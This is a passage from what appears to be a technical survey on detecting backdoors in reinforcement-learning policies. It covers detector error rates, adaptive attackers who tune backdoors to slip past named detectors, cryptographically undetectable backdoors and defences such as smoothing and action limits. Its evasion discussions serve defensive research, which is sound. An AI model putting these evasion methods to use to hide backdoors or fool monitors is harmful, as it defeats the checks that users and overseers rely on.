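where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The lava-crossing detector had a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 3%. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a trigger, a million rollouts would produce:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |

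When triggered rollouts are rare, only 920 of the detector's 30,890 alarms are real, or about 3%, compared with 97% when clean and triggered rollouts are equally common. For half of the alarms to be real at the lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.09%.

The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of a trigger from 0.1% to 3%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 12,000. A defender who acts on every alarm would interrupt about 33 clean rollouts for every triggered one. This makes sense if a triggered rollout does more than 33 times as much damage as an unnecessary stop. For example, a car could slow down at every alarm, but calling out an engineer each time would be too disruptive.

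The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. An attacker decides when to use the trigger, so the true rate could be zero for months and then high for an hour. A defender can repeat the calculation for several base rates to see whether the decision changes.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the defender adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.03² = 0.09%, and the true positive rate to 0.92² = 84.6%. Almost half of the alarms are then real, but the share of missed triggers rises from 8% to 15%.

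Independence is hard to achieve. A harmless but unfamiliar scene may set off both detectors, especially if both read the same activations. If ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, they both flag a clean rollout with probability

0.03² + ρ · 0.03 · 0.97

The table shows the results for a million rollouts, assuming that the detectors still miss triggers independently.

| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
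|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 920 | 29,970 | 3.0% |
| Both, independent | 846 | 899 | 48.5% |
| Both, ρ = 0.1 | 846 | 3,806 | 18.2% |
| Both, ρ = 0.5 | 846 | 15,435 | 5.2% |
| Either, independent | 994 | 59,041 | 1.7% |

A correlation of 0.1 between detectors' mistakes removes most of the benefit of adding another detector, and at 0.5 the addition hardly helps. A check that uses a different source of information, such as a separate camera, is more likely to make different mistakes.

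The defender can measure the overlap by running the additional detector on clean rollouts that the original one has flagged. If the additional detector flags 3% of them, the false alarms are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it would flag about 52%. The measurement needs a lot of clean data, because 1,000 clean rollouts yield only about 30 false alarms to check.

### A checklist for claims of stealth and detection

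For a claim that a backdoor is stealthy:

- What did the researchers measure, and who is supposed not to notice?
- Does the trigger work reliably in the same policies that they call stealthy?
- Did they set an equivalence margin in advance, and does the whole 90% interval lie within it?
- How many policies did they train, and how much do the clean ones differ from each other?

For a claim that a detector works:

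- Are the error rates per step, per rollout or per policy, and how much do they vary between policies?
- How often did the alarm come in time to prevent the harm?
- Did the threshold come from separate clean data, and does it still work on new tasks?
- What share of alarms would be real at a plausible base rate?
- If the claim relies on several detectors, how often do they raise the same false alarms?

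## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the error rates so far come from attacks designed without the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to get past it, which can change the results completely. For example, the projection filter worked well against an ordinary attack on Q\*bert but not against an adaptive one.

A defence can also look strong because the attack was designed to defeat its competitors. Yu and colleagues tested an attack that keeps the altered rewards within limits. SHINE and BIRD, which rely on unusual rewards, recovered 72% and 64% of the lost performance, compared with 107% and 88% against ordinary attacks. (Above 100%, the defended policy does better than a clean one.) BehaviorGuard recovered 109%, but it doesn't use rewards, so the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn of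 "cat-and-mouse games", in which one group publishes a detector and another publishes a backdoor that evades it.

### What a fair test should state

A fair adaptive test specifies:

- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker has the exact detector, including its threshold, or only the published method.
- **Budget:** how much of the training the attacker controls, and how many attempts they get.
- **Goal:** how often the trigger has to work, and how well the policy has to perform without it. Otherwise a backdoor that does nothing would count as undetected.
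- **Cost:** how much weaker the attack becomes when it avoids detection.

The evaluator should then report the result for the attacker's best version, not the average. The invented example below has three versions of a backdoor. The last column assumes that every detection prevents the harm and that detection doesn't depend on whether the attack works.

| Version | Trigger works | Detected | Works and goes undetected |
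|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Partly adapted | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| Fully adapted | 20% | 5% | 19% |

The attacker would choose the partly adapted version, which does about six times as much undetected harm as the original. Testing only the two extreme versions would miss it.

A failed adaptive attack shows only that one method failed. The rule of three can't turn such failures into an upper limit on the risk, because the methods researchers try aren't a random sample of what attackers could do.

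### PolicyGuard's adaptive tests

Guo and Huang gave their attacker PolicyGuard's fitted model, which scores how unfamiliar each step is. The attacker chose triggered actions that scored about the same as normal play and then trained the backdoor as in BACKDOORL. The tests used You Shall Not Pass and the race between humanoids.

The backdoor did not work at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, or at higher rates up to 40%. Above 40% it became more effective, but the policy won far fewer games when the trigger was absent, and the uncertainty score under attack rose well above its normal level. Guo and Huang conclude that attackers "cannot simultaneously maintain attack efficacy, clean performance, and stealthiness".

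That conclusion is too general for a test of one strategy in two games. The same people designed the detector and the attack, and they had little reason to keep improving the attack until it worked. The drop in normal performance also protects only users who know how well the policy should play. Someone who has never seen a clean version might accept the weaker one.

An appendix adds another strategy, in which the attacker optimised a visual trigger for Breakout to look familiar to PolicyGuard. The AUC was 0.837, only slightly below the 0.869 for an ordinary trigger. But in both tests, Guo and Huang updated PolicyGuard's model after the attacker had prepared for the earlier version. They offer two explanations for the Breakout result:

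- The trigger was fitted too closely to the old model to fool the new one.
- The triggered actions change what the policy observes next, so the rollout soon looks unusual even if the trigger itself doesn't.

If the first explanation is the main one, PolicyGuard could do much worse against an attacker who has the exact model in use. If the second is, the defender would still be protected. Reporting the AUC for both the old and the updated model would help to show which explanation is the main one, but Guo and Huang give it only for the updated model.

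### PolicyCleanse's known weakness

PolicyCleanse, which searches for opponent movements that lower a policy's reward, correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each type of robot and game in its main experiments. Guo and colleagues then tested an attacker who made the triggered policy lose more slowly. This backdoor escaped detection in all four games after 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment in each. The researchers list sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation of the method.

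Avoiding detection reduced the attack's effectiveness by more than 19.6%, and the triggered policy took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. In three of the games, it failed about as rarely as a clean policy. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers therefore have little incentive to evade detection this way, and that a slow failure gives people more time to intervene. They acknowledge that a more advanced attack might escape detection without becoming weaker.

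A defender could respond by watching the policy for longer than the default 50 steps after the opponent stops moving. But an attacker who knew the new limit could adjust the backdoor again, so it is useful to measure how much harm the backdoor can still do at each limit.

### Detectors without an adaptive test

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimise behavioural drift to future work. If every backdoor causes drift, as they argue, BehaviorGuard should do well in an adaptive test, but no one has run one yet. An attacker could also plan around its published rule of waiting for five abnormal steps in a row.

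The main experiments on activation detectors don't include an attacker who knows the detector. Vyas and colleagues assume a sophisticated attacker, and their missing-tile trigger was in effect an adaptive test of the projection filter. But they trained the backdoor used to test their own detector without trying to keep the activations normal. They write that their results show potential "even against sophisticated adversaries". The experiment supports this for attackers who hide the trigger in the environment, but not for attackers who also hide its effect on the neurons. All three attacks in TMT's main experiments were published before TMT.

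The published accuracy of these detectors therefore applies to attackers who don't account for them. In a fair test of the lava detector, the attacker would know which 64 neurons it monitors, their normal ranges and the threshold. The detection rate would include only backdoors that still send the agent into the lava.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theory can sometimes settle what experiments with particular attackers cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time satisfies

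|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The true positive rate is then practically equal to the false positive rate, even for tests that nobody has invented yet.

They prove that such backdoors exist in three settings:

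| Setting | What the tester can do | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Query the model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features | Read the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices are hard | One hidden layer with cosine functions |
| Random ReLU networks | Read the weights and training data | Sparse PCA, a search for a faint pattern in a few variables, is hard | One hidden layer with ReLU |

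Most cryptographers accept the first assumption, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems. In the last two settings, reading the activations on clean inputs doesn't help, because a test with access to the weights can already compute those activations.

The signature backdoor should also work in policies that take one observation at a time, and neither a trigger search nor clean rollouts would reveal it. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the network. The attacker also needs precise control over the observation to use the backdoor, which is difficult through a camera. Goldwasser and colleagues do describe a variant that tolerates some noise.

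The results for testers who can read the weights are harder to apply. They cover networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output layer. Deep reinforcement learning normally trains every layer, and it is unknown whether such a backdoor would survive that. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for AI agents, states that the classifier constructions can't be reused directly for agents that reason and use tools over several steps. Such agents need a new construction, which may still be possible.

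These results don't rule out detection during an attack. In the random Fourier setting, the same change activates the backdoor on every input, so a defender who captures one triggered input and its original version learns the trigger. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness because each input needs its own signature.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection at the moment of use. They describe it as a game:

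1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that gives a different output from f on x\*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

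The defender can read the complete function they receive, but has no clean copy for comparison.

The attacker must not know the trigger x\* when choosing f. Suppose each available function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* could choose the f that outputs 1 on x\*, then replace it with an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would see f\* and x\*, a function and an input on which it outputs 0. A clean function paired with a random input nearly always looks the same, so the defender could only guess.

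With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the set of available functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which these functions can produce every combination of outputs. For three inputs, for example, there are eight combinations.

The defender can reach this level by training new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's outputs. Each new function predicts the output for the input in question, and the defender raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. This works because a small sample rarely contains any of the altered inputs. With enough new functions, the chance of an error is provably at most about 15dε, which is 0.15% for d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000.

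A rarer trigger therefore makes this detection easier, although it makes a backdoor harder to find in clean rollouts. But for complex functions, ε must be very small. If a network had a VC dimension of 10,000, ε would have to be below about 1 in 15 million to keep the error under 1%.

The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever there is a fast way to learn the functions. However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing for logical circuits of polynomial size. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast method can detect triggers in all networks,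 even if the defender has the weights and the triggered input. Networks from ordinary training may still be easier to check.

### Detection from the way a function computes its output

Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree checks one input variable after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender only needs to count the checks, because random inputs rarely need many. Suppose the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and the tree has 1,000 leaves. An input reaches a given leaf k checks deep with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it needs 20 or more checks with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

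If the backdoor changes the tree's output on no more than one input in 2⁴⁰, the original and backdoored trees must together make at least 40 checks on the trigger. With fewer checks, they would disagree on more inputs than that. The original tree almost always makes fewer than 20, in which case the backdoored one must make more than 20. Raising an alarm at 20 checks therefore keeps the rates of false alarms and missed backdoors to at most about 0.1% each.

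Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output. Activation detectors apply a similar idea to neural networks, but without a proof. The paper also gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives only common input patterns. A detector that looked for rare patterns one gate at a time would miss the backdoor, which is a reason to doubt detectors that check neurons separately.

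Unlike the attacker in the game, someone attacking a policy usually chooses the trigger, so the defender's guarantees may not hold. The negative result for circuits still applies, because an attacker with more freedom can do at least as well. The game also uses a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas a policy's actions affect what it observes next.

A policy often has to take several bad actions before it fails, which gives the defender more chances to detect the attack. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of detecting each bad action, it would have a 92% chance of detecting at least one of seven. The real figure would be lower because successive actions resemble each other, and repeated checks also produce more false alarms.

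### Does avoiding detection always weaken the attack?

Defenders often argue that a backdoor can't be both harmful and hard to detect. This argument is most convincing when the detector measures the harm itself. PolicyCleanse looks for lost reward, so to avoid detection, an attacker who wants the policy to lose has to make it lose less or more slowly, and its adaptive test showed this tradeoff.

Activations have no such fixed link to harm, because different computations can lead to the same action. The GoBA backdoor showed that movements have no such link either, and the signature construction shows that a dormant backdoor doesn't have to weaken the policy's ordinary performance. The difficulty of evading one detector is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of evading another, so each needs its own test.

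### Secret and varied detectors

A defender can keep some details of the detector secret. Suppose a trigger makes 10 of 256 neurons behave unusually, and the defender monitors 64. An attacker who knows which neurons the defender monitors might be able to avoid them all. If the defender chooses the 64 at random after receiving the policy, the chance of missing all 10 is only about 5%.

Keeping the selection of neurons secret has limits, because an attacker could try to make all 256 look normal. An attacker who can see when the monitor raises an alarm could also learn its rules by trial and error. Changing the selection regularly helps, as does making it after the attacker has delivered the policy and can no longer alter it. In the settings of Goldwasser and colleagues, secrecy doesn't help with screening, because their result covers every efficient test the tester's access allows.

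Secrecy also matters for smoothing, a defence that needs no detection. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, a trigger that moves the input by a distance r can change the average probability of an action by at most

2Φ(r/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 0.1σ, the limit is 4 percentage points. For r = 4σ, it is 95 points, which is hardly any protection. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger to withstand it. More noise would help, but it would also make the policy perform worse.

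### Combined signals and verified training

An attacker facing several detectors must evade all of them at once. But how often the detectors miss the same ordinary attacks doesn't predict how much combining them helps, because an adaptive attacker looks for a backdoor that they all miss. A signal the attacker can't control, such as a record of where a delivery ended up, is harder to evade.

A customer who pays someone else for computing power can also ask for a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training program. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the proof must cover the program's random numbers, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant their hidden-layer backdoors. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof doesn't help customers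 who rely on the provider to design the training, and for reinforcement learning the simulator would also have to be trustworthy.

### Limits on what the policy may do

Since a detector may miss an adaptive attack, the defender should also limit the damage a policy can do. A speed limit built into a robot's motors works whether or not the detector raises an alarm. After an alarm, the defender can impose stricter limits, switch to a safe default action or hand control to a person.

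An adaptive test should include the system's response to an alarm and measure the remaining harm. BehaviorGuard, for example, replaces the policy's action only half the time during an alarm, so a single harmful action could still get through. The response must also be safe when there is no backdoor, because an attacker who knows the detector could set off alarms on purpose. If a car stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm, someone could make it stop in fast traffic by placing a strange object beside the motorway.
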